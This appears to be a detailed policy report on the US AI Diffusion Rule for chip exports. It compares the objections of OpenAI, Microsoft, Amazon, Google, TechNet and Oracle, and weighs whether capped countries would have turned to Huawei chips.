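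India has no defence treaty with the United States, so it would have had to qualify through the principles. Although it holds elections, the test concerns how a country uses AI, so officials would have had to decide whether Indian practice met it. They would also have had to judge the risk of diversion, including resale to Russia, which is in Tier 3. If India passed, its companies and their subsidiaries in Germany or Japan could have bought chips without a cap. If it declined to endorse principles written in Washington and had no history of diversion, it would have fallen into the gap between the tiers. From the definitions, I think OpenAI would have wanted India in Tier 1, though they do not guarantee it a place there.

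The United Arab Emirates is harder to place. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies, but the principles do not require elections, so its government could have made the commitment. US officials' trust in that commitment would have depended mostly on the third principle, about using AI to control citizens. American exporters had needed a licence to send top AI chips there since 2023. This requirement suggests officials saw some risk, but it does not establish a "history of failing" to stop diversion.

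The UAE's tier would have mattered a great deal to an Emirati company that wanted to own a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. In Tier 1, the company would automatically have met the condition on corporate control. In Tier 2, it would have had to meet Tier 1's security requirements, which could include control by a company based in Tier 1, so it might have had to give up control of its own data centre. Under the Diffusion Rule, the same company could have applied for national validated status and held that many chips by the end of 2025. OpenAI's plan could therefore have been either much looser or stricter for the UAE than the rule. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that the UAE was one of the countries where OpenAI later explored building data centres.

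Of the four countries, only Singapore has a smuggling case described earlier in this report. Its prosecutors had charged three men over the $390 million server transactions shortly before OpenAI sent its letter. The case could count against Singapore, because the servers passed through it, or in its favour, because its authorities caught the suspects. The destination also matters, because Lehane asked about the risk of diversion to any country outside Tier 1 when describing Tier 1, but about a history of diversion to Tier 3 when describing Tier 2. The servers went to Malaysia. If Malaysia was outside Tier 1 and the servers stayed there, the case could have kept Singapore out of Tier 1 without qualifying it for Tier 2.

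### No known comment to BIS

OpenAI is not publicly known to have sent BIS a comment on the Diffusion Rule, though it may have sent one, since the Federal Register's entry for the rule does not name commenters. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and OpenAI propose automating U.S. tech export controls* (2020) reports that the two companies proposed ways to automate export controls during an earlier BIS comment period, in 2020.

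The March letter is therefore OpenAI's most detailed known statement on the rule, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, also testified to the Senate on 8 May. OpenAI's announcement of the letter described the changes it wanted only as "updates" to the rule (OpenAI, 2025). A comment to BIS would have been the natural place to propose wording for the new tiers and say who would judge a country's commitment.

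OpenAI was also talking to officials directly. It wrote in a May 2025 statement on security in its programme for partner countries that it was "proactively engaging" with government bodies, including those that oversee export controls. It may have made more specific requests in those conversations than in the letter.

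## Microsoft, Amazon and Google's objections to limits on partner countries

Microsoft asked for a simpler change than OpenAI, which wanted to rewrite the test for joining Tier 1. Microsoft wanted the government to remove the quantity limits, stop placing US partner countries in Tier 2, and keep the security conditions. Amazon also objected to the limits but did not propose a replacement. Google complained about the burden on American cloud companies without mentioning partner countries.

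### Microsoft's change of tone

Nvidia attacked the rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released it, but Microsoft did not. *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (Swanson, 2025) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident the company could "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and meet the needs of customers around the world. An Associated Press report published by WOKV predicted that the rule would not hinder expansion by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because trusted companies could get exemptions.

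Six weeks later, Smith asked the Trump administration to remove a central part of the rule. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a blog post of 27 February, he separated the rule's "qualitative" provisions from its "quantitative" ones:

- Keep the requirement that chips go to certified, secure data centres, the operators' duties to prevent diversion, and the restrictions on how adversaries can use AI services.
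- Give the Commerce Department enough resources to approve applications faster and catch more smuggling.
- Remove the quantitative caps.
- Stop placing American friends and allies in Tier 2.

He also wanted a shorter and simpler text than the 41 pages in the Federal Register. His examples of countries in the wrong tier were Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

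Smith promised in January to meet the security standards, and he still praised them in his February post. His January assurance that Microsoft could meet its customers' needs under the rule is harder to reconcile with the post, which described customers in Tier 2 countries as worried that a shortage of American technology would hold back their economies. These claims could both be true if Microsoft expected to have enough capacity and its customers doubted it, but then the limits were a smaller obstacle to Microsoft itself than the post implied.

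### Why customers cared about future supply

Smith mainly argued that customers must be confident they can buy the computing power they will need later. A limit can therefore put customers off long before anyone reaches it. A bank or health ministry that moves its systems to a cloud may depend on that cloud for a decade, and moving them again is expensive, so the customer cares more about whether Microsoft will have enough chips in five years than whether it has enough this year.

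The rule did give customers reasons for doubt that Smith did not discuss. The country cap covered only 2025 to 2027, and BIS had not set limits for later years. Universal validated status replaced that cap with the limits of 25 per cent for Tier 2 and 7 per cent for any one country, but a Polish customer could not check how close Microsoft was to either. The room left for Poland also depended on how much Microsoft built in other Tier 2 countries, such as India or the UAE. A company that split its 25 per cent evenly among the nine Tier 2 countries Smith named could have put less than 3 per cent in each.

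The caps were looser than the word suggests. They limited shares of a company's total computing power, so the amount it could put abroad would grow as it built more at home. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected a solid majority of its computing power to stay there. By its own account, it would already have met the requirement to keep half at home.

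Smith's main example was Poland, where he and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, had just announced a $700 million expansion. That is less than 1 per cent of $80 billion. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, and Microsoft already had other data centres in Poland, so this does not prove that the company was far below the 7 per cent limit. But Smith never said that Microsoft was close to the limit, in Poland or anywhere else.

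Smith also named no customer that had cancelled or delayed a contract. His argument is plausible but depends on a judgement about how customers think. He was better placed than most people to make that judgement, but he also had an obvious interest in it.

In July 2026, more than a year after the government abandoned the rule, Smith was still arguing that people would not buy American services without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply" (Fortune, 2026). The caps were gone by then, so they cannot have been the only source of doubt. Any sudden American restriction could also make customers doubt their supply, as could a slow or unpredictable approval process under the security conditions Smith wanted to keep. The risk of such a process may be one reason he asked for more staff and money at the Commerce Department.

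Smith's second argument was that exports of cloud services helped pay for Microsoft's investment at home, and that its foreign data centres used American goods, such as electrical generators made in Indiana and shipped to Poland. The Biden administration had worried about the opposite effect. According to Swanson, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the rule would stop AI capacity from moving abroad as chip and battery manufacturing had.

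Sullivan and Smith were partly talking about different data centres. Sullivan meant the infrastructure for training the most advanced models, while Smith meant data centres that run AI services and respond faster to nearby customers. The rule restricted frontier training separately, but its 7 and 25 per cent limits covered both kinds of computing. Smith's argument is therefore much stronger for data centres that only run finished models.

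### A gap in Microsoft's plan

Two of Smith's February requests conflicted. The rule imposed its strictest security conditions on companies with validated status, which they sought mainly so they could build in Tier 2 countries. If BIS had simply moved Poland to Tier 1, an American cloud company could have built there without meeting the conditions Smith wanted to keep.

To get both, the government would have had to attach the conditions to the data centre instead of the country. A large site in Warsaw would then have needed the same guards, staff checks and reports whatever tier Poland was in. Smith did not say this explicitly in February, or say whether existing Tier 1 countries should also face the conditions. OpenAI raised the possibility of extra security requirements in Tier 1 in its letter two weeks later, so the question had practical importance for countries such as Germany and Japan.

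### Amazon's brief objection

A few hours after Smith's post appeared, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Bloomberg Television that Amazon shared the concern about limits on "certain countries who are natural allies of the US". He argued that those countries would need more chips, and that if American companies did not provide them, the United States would lose the business and the relationships to other countries that could supply them.

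Jassy said he did not know how the administration felt about the rule. He had reason to be careful, because Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* reported that Trump's team was drawing up tougher versions of some chip controls and pressing allies to tighten theirs. According to TipRanks, a financial news site, Jassy was also encouraged that the administration "cares about what business thinks".

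Jassy's comments, which TipRanks described as an echo of Microsoft's post, repeated only Microsoft's complaint. In the reported remarks he did not ask for an end to all caps, defend the security conditions or mention funding for BIS. His phrase "natural allies" is also narrower than Smith's list, which included India and Indonesia. If he meant the phrase literally, the government could have satisfied him by moving a few close partners into Tier 1 and keeping the caps for everyone else. One phrase from a television interview is too little to establish that he wanted this, but the interview also does not show that Amazon supported Microsoft's whole plan.

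Amazon also sent the White House science office an Action Plan submission, as did Microsoft and Meta, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of these submissions in April. It is unclear whether Amazon discussed the Diffusion Rule in its submission, so Jassy's few sentences are the best evidence of the company's position.

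Meta's position on the rule is also unclear, despite its submission, and so is that of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Neither company's silence is evidence that it supported the rule.

### Google and "disproportionate burdens"

Google submitted its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) to the White House science office on 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's letter, and gave export controls two paragraphs. Google supported the rule's national security goals but warned that it might be counterproductive. It argued that Biden-era AI export rules, including this one, imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

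Google did not say which burdens it meant or what they were disproportionate to. The requirement to keep half of a company's computing power in the United States fits the description well, because it applied only to American companies. A Japanese or French company with universal validated status had no such minimum at home and could put as much computing power as it liked in other Tier 1 countries. An American cloud company expanding quickly in Germany could therefore have reached a limit that a Japanese competitor did not face.

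Google may also have meant the security conditions, which would put it at odds with Microsoft. Those conditions included FedRAMP High, the US government's cloud security standard. In a separate part of the submission, about government purchasing, Google called the existing accreditation and procurement system a "labyrinth" and asked for faster FedRAMP approvals, but it did not connect that complaint to the Diffusion Rule. Still, Google had little reason to welcome FedRAMP as a condition for building in Malaysia when it already found the process slow for selling to the US government.

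Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all wanted BIS to have more resources. Anthropic wanted them so that BIS could review more orders, including small ones, while Microsoft and Google wanted it to process applications faster and enforce the rules better. Google also wanted the agency to simplify its licensing and to modernise, using AI to monitor supply chains and detect smuggling.

In its own summary of the submission, Google asks for export controls that protect national security and let American companies provide AI services abroad. The summary does not include the complaint or mention the Diffusion Rule.

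Google promised BIS a more detailed analysis by 15 May, the last day for comments. It is unclear whether the company filed one. The government decided to drop the rule before that deadline. A senator announced Trump's decision on 8 May and, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS began to rescind the rule on 13 May.

Without that analysis, Google's position is hard to compare with the others. Google did not ask the government to remove the caps, change any country's tier or rescind the rule, and it did not defend any part of the rule.

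### What TechNet wanted to keep

TechNet, an American technology industry association, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 20 March. Only its president, Linda Moore, signed the letter, and it names no member companies. The letter is therefore evidence of the association's position, not Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's. An association's members may disagree with parts of its letters, since the staff have to write something that most members can accept.

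TechNet (2025) argued that the caps would not meet the needs of middle-tier countries such as Brazil, India, Israel, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It wanted the government to offer such countries more computing power in return for stronger security agreements. This would have extended the rule's existing provision for doubling a cap. Anthropic made a similar suggestion the following month.

TechNet also warned that exporters would have to collect data on worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors. The rule gives this warning only limited support, because BIS was to count exports against each country's cap and small buyers were to certify their own yearly totals. An exporter might have wanted its competitors' figures to predict when a country would reach its cap, but that is different from having to collect them.

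TechNet's letter proposed keeping several parts of the rule that it considered improvements, including the licence exception for Tier 1, the exception for companies that develop and make chips, and "more flexibility on small purchases". Anthropic saw the flexibility on small purchases as a loophole and wanted BIS to lower the threshold.

TechNet also preferred a "country approach" to one based on end use, meaning what a particular buyer plans to do with the chips. That is almost the reverse of Microsoft's idea, which depended on who ran a data centre and how securely. It also conflicts with TechNet's own request for controls that target specific risks instead of broad restrictions, because a limit on everyone in Brazil is a broad restriction. Companies find it easier to look up a country on a list than to investigate each customer, and perhaps that is what TechNet meant, but it did not explain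 how to combine the two requests.

Other parts of the letter were closer to Smith's position. TechNet asked for better resources for BIS and for clear security standards to replace "arbitrary computing power thresholds". It also wanted the government to stop distinguishing between open and closed models. This could have meant lifting the licence requirement for the weights of closed models or extending it to open ones. Given the rest of the letter, I think TechNet meant the first.

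### The Senate hearing of 8 May

When the companies' leaders testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, its Republican chair, said in his opening statement that Trump had confirmed he would rescind the rule (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Cruz added that he and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had urged the Biden administration not to adopt it.

The four witnesses were Smith, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Nobody from Anthropic, Amazon or Google testified, so no witness defended the rule as a whole.

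In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked the administration to revise the rule, again arguing that it should remove the caps and keep the security standards. When Senator Andy Kim asked how Congress could help American AI spread abroad, Smith replied that the Commerce Department had already drafted the kind of security controls the country needed. He said the problem was the caps, which gave 120 nations the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. He compared AI to other critical infrastructure, for which no country would want to rely on a supplier that might run short.

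Near the end, Cruz asked each witness what should replace the rule. Their answers differed more than their shared dislike of it might suggest.

Altman was glad that Trump was rescinding the Diffusion Rule but thought some constraints were necessary. He wanted policy to aim at "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", a phrase close to one in OpenAI's March letter. He did not mention the letter's three tiers or its democratic principles, but distinguished between training models and running them. OpenAI intended to train its models and build its largest data centres in the United States, and to work with partners on data centres abroad that would run finished models.

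The Diffusion Rule had made much the same distinction. Altman was stricter about where the most important models should be created. He thought this should happen only in the United States, while the rule also allowed it in the other Tier 1 countries. But he presented this mostly as OpenAI's intention and did not ask for a law requiring it. He also did not say how large the foreign data centres could be, a limit that the rule's caps had set.

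Intrator objected to how the rule was made. He told Cruz that national security came first, but that companies had not had enough opportunity to take part in designing the rule. They could comment formally only once it was already in effect. CoreWeave could still have commented then, but it would have been asking BIS to change tiers and percentages the agency had already chosen.

He did not propose a replacement. In his opening statement he had said that export controls and trade agreements could be "calibrated" to protect national security and also spread American technology, but he did not say how. He also did not mention the limits on location, although they would have left CoreWeave less room abroad than its larger competitors. CoreWeave managed more than 250,000 AI chips in more than 30 data centres across 15 American states. If each chip had counted as one H100 and CoreWeave had won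 universal status, it could have kept about 62,500 of them in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 17,500 in any one country.

Su wanted simple rules that allies could easily follow. She welcomed the rescission as Altman had, and Intrator said he would echo them both. Smith's answer did not include a welcome. He spoke of an approach that could be "retained", and described it in more detail than he had in February. Companies should be able to export even the most advanced chips to data centres that met four conditions:

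- a trusted provider runs the data centre
- it meets physical security and cybersecurity standards
- it has protections against diversion of the chips
- it has controls to stop the Chinese military from using the chips or models remotely, and to prevent uses such as designing biological or nuclear weapons

Smith said the controls against the Chinese military should apply whatever country the data centre was in. Attaching the conditions to the data centre and its operator largely closed the gap in his earlier plan. The US could then have lifted the quantity limit on a Polish site while keeping its security conditions.

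It left open who would count as a trusted provider. If the term had covered only American companies, partner countries would have had plenty of chips but would have had to rent them from firms such as Microsoft. Smith gave a broader answer in July 2025, two months after the rescission began. He presented an American deal with the UAE as a model for others and said other companies should also be able to qualify, such as G42, an Emirati AI company and Microsoft partner, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). The Diffusion Rule had offered companies like G42 a similar route through national validated status. The main difference was that national status came with a limit on quantity, which Smith did not want.

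## Oracle's case against the whole design

Oracle objected to the Diffusion Rule's limits on quantity, its security conditions, and the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips itself. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted to drop the quantity limits but keep the security conditions. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, made the company's case in three blog posts, the first published more than three weeks before BIS released the rule. He wanted the government to regulate certain dangerous uses and very large data centres, and to leave the rest of cloud computing alone.

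### Three posts in seven weeks

In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) responded on 19 December to a draft of the rule that was more than 200 pages long. He presented a choice between supplying the world with American AI infrastructure and holding it back to buy time. He compared the draft to the Clipper Chip, the Clinton administration's failed 1990s plan for encryption that the government could unlock. He objected mainly to the country quotas, the list of favoured countries and the control on model weights.

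He pointed out that a developer could escape the control on model weights by publishing them, after which anyone could download them. The rule published in January 2025 did not close this loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now.

Glueck (2025) added to his case on 5 January in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He proposed an alternative to the rule, criticised its security standard and claimed that the rule would shrink the chip market for American firms by 80 per cent. He also conceded more about the dangers of AI. In December he had cited a RAND study which found that current language models gave no meaningful help to someone planning a large biological attack, though he accepted that later models might. In January he listed weapons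 work among the uses that governments must control.

The third post, *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), appeared on 4 February and was the only one about the rule's published text. Glueck attacked the limits on where cloud companies could put their chips. He asked the Trump administration to withdraw the rule and start again with a "notice of proposed rulemaking", the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and hears objections before deciding. He thought a 90-day delay would be acceptable for the country. All three posts also warned that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones.

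It is unclear whether Oracle filed a comment with BIS or an Action Plan submission. Nobody from the company testified at the Senate hearing in May, so the posts are the best evidence of its position. They are polemics and contain no proposed regulatory wording.

### Ordinary business features and a few giant sites

Glueck began his alternative with how customers use AI chips in commercial clouds: banks detect fraud, shops recommend products, and software companies add AI agents to payroll or customer service programs. Cloud companies had already spread such chips across hundreds or thousands of data centres, in numbers he considered too small to threaten national security. He described most of these chips as "on rails", meaning that the systems around them limit their other uses.

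He argued that training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips and so much electricity that nobody could hide the site. The government could therefore identify the very large sites, find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate those sites.

Glueck accepted controls on two activities outside the United States: using AI to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, and developing frontier models that could lead to artificial general intelligence. He made no exception for allies, so the second control could have been stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which let Tier 1 companies train frontier models in Germany or Japan, though "controlled" activities would not necessarily have been banned.

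Much depends on how large a frontier site has to be. The rule's threshold for a controlled model was 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, the total is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

About 29,000 H100s could therefore do the job in 100 days. That supports Glueck's claim that nobody could train a frontier model on a few spare payroll servers, but it is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips he had in mind. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with that many chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre. An observer could tell from the electricity use that the site was big, but not what it was computing.

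### The objection to FedRAMP High

American cloud companies needed universal validated status to build at scale in Tier 2 countries, and the status required security matching FedRAMP High. Glueck objected that the US government had designed the standard for its own sensitive data, not a retailer's or a bank's. Most commercial data centres did not meet it and had no reason to. Oracle had been through the process, and he warned that the audits, staffing rules and access controls would change the economics of building data centres around the world.

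The Bureau of Industry and Security had a reason for the standard. It told validated companies to treat the weights of advanced models, and the secret techniques for training them, as information needing the highest level of protection. That protection makes sense at a site that stores a frontier model, but the same paragraph covered every validated data centre, including one that only detected credit card fraud. It also added nine controls from the federal security catalogue and parts of a Defense Department construction standard. Glueck's objection is persuasive for sites that never hold a frontier model.

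In February he went further and said that no data centre abroad could comply. One FedRAMP High control, SA-9(5), requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. If he was right, universal status would have been useless, since its purpose was to let companies build abroad. BIS asked for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, not for FedRAMP approval, and surely did not mean to include the location requirement. But the text contained no exemption, and a company about to spend billions would have wanted one in writing.

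Glueck also said that the requirement applied in Tier 1 countries, which was only partly right. An American company could build in Germany without VEU status by signing the Tier 1 certificate. But BIS wrote that "the VEU's datacenters" must comply and did not limit this to Tier 2, so a company that sought the status to build in Malaysia might have had to upgrade its German sites too.

BIS told its officers in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, but the supplement containing the paragraph was still in the federal regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

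### What changed between the drafts and the rule

Some of Glueck's early criticisms do not fit the rule that BIS published. The middle column below relies on his descriptions of the drafts.

| Subject | Drafts, according to Glueck | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 200 pages | 168 pages as released |
| Favoured countries besides the US | 20, including Poland and Switzerland | 18, without those two |
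| Time to comply | 60 days | 120 days, or a year for the main security requirements |
| Small orders | Limited by country-wide caps | Up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year for each buyer, outside the cap |
| Buyers in favoured countries | A certificate and half-yearly reports | A one-time certificate |
| American clouds' foreign sites | A higher cap on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power |

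A 60-day deadline would have fallen in mid-March, two months before the actual one. Glueck gave 60 days as the position "as of this writing", so he did not misreport it, but anyone who repeated the figure after 13 January was wrong.

His account of the low-volume exception is further from the final text. He wrote that caps on a country's total imports would leave the exception "almost meaningless", but the published exception had no such caps. Either BIS changed the exception or Glueck misread the draft, which may have capped total shipments from all exporters to one buyer, as the final text does.

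His conclusion was nearly right for a large cloud company, though, because the group-wide limit would have allowed it only 1,700 H100-equivalents a year across all of Tier 2. That many would have been plenty for a Brazilian hospital buying its own servers.

The January post also listed practical questions, and the published rule answered several:

- **Replacing old chips.** A chip that failed or left the country came off the national total, and its replacement counted at its own, usually higher, rating. If the old chip had arrived before 2025, it had never counted, so the replacement used up the allowance in full.
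- **Banks that run a cloud in their own data centre.** A Tier 1 cloud company could own the chips and count them against the bank's low-volume allowance, if the bank operated them.
- **Sovereign clouds, which keep a government's data under national control.** If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed universal status, which was open only to Tier 1 companies. An American company could not have used its status for a Saudi government cloud run by a Saudi firm.

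The last answer supports Glueck's complaint that the drafters had overlooked how cloud companies do business.

He also complained in January that there had been no consultation or comment period, and wrote that an interim final rule was really a final one. But BIS allowed 120 days for comments, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called "very long", according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official under Biden, told the outlet he understood that officials had lengthened the period because of industry concerns. Complaints like Oracle's may have had some effect, though Horowitz did not mention the company.

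The claim that there was no consultation at all is doubtful. Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* reports that the White House said it had engaged with industry representatives, among others, over the previous ten months. BIS describes a year of work with other departments, intelligence agencies and technical experts, but does not mention companies. Officials may well have met companies for months without showing them the tiers and percentages.

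### Three and a half countries, and 80 per cent

Glueck's February post misinterprets the limits on validated cloud companies. He divided the 25 per cent limit for all of Tier 2 by the 7 per cent limit for any one country, got 3.57, and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half. But 3.57 is the smallest number of countries in which a company could use its full allowance, not the largest. A company could have put 1 per cent in each of 25 countries, and the 7 per cent limit would have encouraged it to spread out.

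He inferred from this that most countries would get no chips from American companies with universal status. He did not mention the other routes, which included licences under the country cap, small orders and national validated status.

Glueck made a better argument in the same post against using percentages at all. He wrote that a given number of chips in a country is either a problem or it isn't, however many the company owns in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 20,000 of them in Malaysia, but a company with 100,000 could not, even though the security risk would have been the same. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep AI infrastructure in the United States, which Jake Sullivan had named as one of the rule's aims. To that extent, Glueck was justified in calling the rule "market allocation".

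He had made almost the opposite complaint in December, predicting that better chips would soon exceed the draft's caps. Percentage limits largely solve that problem because the allowance grows with the company.

Glueck's best-known figure, that the rule would shrink American firms' chip market by 80 per cent, is also his weakest. He gave no calculation for it, only a link to a Wall Street Journal article. Breaking Defense quoted the figure the following week. It may have come from counting countries, since he put 143 of 184 (78 per cent) in Tier 2, but that method would ignore differences in market size, such as that between Iceland and India.

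Oracle's claim that the rule would shrink the market by 80 per cent is not credible as a claim about sales. BIS left sales to the United States and Tier 1 almost unlimited and did not change the rules for Tier 3. The market could have shrunk that much only if Tier 2 had made up at least 80 per cent of it and then bought almost nothing. Microsoft planned to spend more in the United States that year than abroad. The true loss is unknown, since BIS did not publish an estimate.

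### What a use-based rule would have to know

The Diffusion Rule already contained much of what Glueck proposed. It restricted where and for whom validated companies could train frontier models, and it required them to make sure their chips did not support weapons programmes, Tier 3 militaries or unlawful surveillance. BIS also told cloud companies that they should ask any firm from outside Tier 1 that trained a frontier model with their help whether it intended to export the weights. Oracle and BIS therefore disagreed about whether rules on use could work without limits on quantity and location.

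To rely on them alone, BIS or the cloud companies would have to know several things about each large customer:

- who ultimately owns it
- how much computing power it uses in total, including from other cloud companies
- whether it is training a model or running one
- what the model is for

Each of these is hard to establish. A shell company can hide its owner. A customer can train a model in stages with different cloud companies, none of which sees the total. A cloud company can measure how heavily a customer uses its chips, but it may not be able to see the customer's data or code. Glueck agreed to control both frontier training and weapons research, but only frontier training uses enough chips to stand out. Weapons research is harder to spot because it may need few chips and can look like ordinary drug discovery.

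The best reply to Oracle is that BIS decides on a licence before the chips leave, when all it knows about their use is what the buyer has told it. A limit on quantity is crude and restricts many harmless buyers, but it reduces the damage when a buyer lies.

A rule about use would also not address the risks of a location. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says that cloud companies go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that those places may be unreliable partners or within Beijing's reach. Glueck agreed that power and bandwidth decide where data centres go, but saw this as a reason for the government to stay out. A data centre full of harmless hospital software could still become a security problem if the host government seized it, and BIS required validated companies to plan for such a seizure.

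Glueck answered that cloud companies own their chips and know where the chips are and how customers use them. Even if this oversight prevents diversion, it covers only chips that a trusted cloud company runs. It does not cover a Malaysian firm that buys its own servers, and the servers in the Singapore fraud case went to Malaysia. His argument therefore supports exempting trusted cloud companies from the quantity limits more than it supports abolishing the worldwide licence.

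Glueck's plan might also have required American cloud companies to disclose more than the rule did. The rule required companies with national validated status to give BIS customer lists every six months, but not companies with universal status, which Oracle hoped to get. Glueck wanted the government to know who the customers of very large sites were, but he did not say how large a site had to be or how officials would get the names. A foreign bank or ministry might have minded that disclosure more than a cap it would never reach.

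## Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips instead?

Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI all warned that countries short of American chips would turn to China. This was the critics' main factual claim. If they were right, the Diffusion Rule would have driven customers away from American firms without making computing power scarcer. Anthropic assumed the opposite, writing that other countries could get advanced computing power on a large scale only by investing in American infrastructure and complying with American controls.

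### The 5G comparison

Microsoft made the strongest version of this claim. Brad Smith wrote in February 2025 that the rule would help China spread its AI technology much as it had spread 5G mobile networks, and that it was "obvious" where Tier 2 countries would turn. Smith did not explain the comparison, but the likely reasoning is that a country that buys a mobile network keeps it for years, trains engineers on it and tends to buy upgrades from the same supplier. A supplier can win that business with a product that is good enough and available when the buyer is choosing, even if it isn't the best. If AI data centres work the same way, American suppliers could lose a customer for a decade because of a temporary chip shortage, and Huawei could spend the revenue on developing better chips.

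The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, told BIS that the caps would push customers towards other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure technology. Seven Republican senators similarly predicted in a letter that capped buyers would choose cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

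The comparison with 5G is weakest on supply. Huawei could make 5G equipment in large volumes, and no American company sold a full competing range. In AI chips, American companies had the leading products and Huawei could not make enough. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in early 2025 that China could not replace American chips in the short term and would probably put its own needs first.

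The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a sensible test for any export control: whether buyers can get comparable foreign products in large enough quantities to defeat it. Applied to the Diffusion Rule, that means checking four things:

- how many AI chips Chinese companies could make
- how many were left after Chinese customers had bought theirs
- whether the chips were good enough for the work foreign buyers had in mind
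- whether those buyers wanted more than the rule let them buy, or rent from American companies

### How many chips Huawei could make and spare

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia, and estimates of its output differ widely. CSIS cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The 1.8 million may be a running total rather than one year's output, which could explain part of the gap.

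The 910C's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 780 trillion operations per second, about 79 per cent of an H100's. By this rough conversion, Huawei's entire output for 2025 would have equalled at most about 158,000 H100s on Kessler's figure, or just over three country caps. On SemiAnalysis's figure, it would have equalled between 510,000 and 1.4 million H100s, depending on the mix of models, or roughly 10 to 28 caps. Even the higher estimate would have left little for export if Chinese buyers wanted most of the chips. SemiAnalysis expected American companies to install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States over the same period, most of them faster than Huawei's.

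To explain the low output, Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 per cent of Huawei's 910B chips came out of the factory free of defects, a share that had not improved since 2020. A low yield makes each usable chip more expensive and reduces the number a factory can produce, but total output also depends on how many factories Huawei can use.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each 910C contains two.) The 600,000 chips would equal about 470,000 H100s, or more than nine country caps. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September 2026, found that limited production capacity was still keeping Huawei from meeting demand. Huawei had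 recently raised the price of its new 950DT chip by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

American controls on China probably contributed to this shortage. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's most advanced chips directly, so more of them needed Huawei's, which left fewer Huawei chips for Malaysia or the Gulf. The critics' warning would have been more plausible if Chinese companies could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

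Beijing could still have told Huawei to export some chips despite the shortage at home, because it backs a campaign to spread Chinese AI technology abroad. By Kessler's figure, a tenth of Huawei's output would have been 20,000 chips, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. That would have been enough for a few national projects but less than a third of one country's cap. A tenth of the 910Cs planned for 2026 would have nearly filled one country's cap.

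### Anthropic's comparison of computing power per watt

Anthropic compared two generations of Huawei and Nvidia chips by dividing each chip's peak speed by its rated power:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Rated power (watts) | Speed per watt | Relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
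| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

Huawei's 910C achieves half the speed per watt of Nvidia's GB200 (1.04 ÷ 2.08). Between the two generations, Nvidia improved speed per watt by 167 per cent and Huawei by only 14 per cent.

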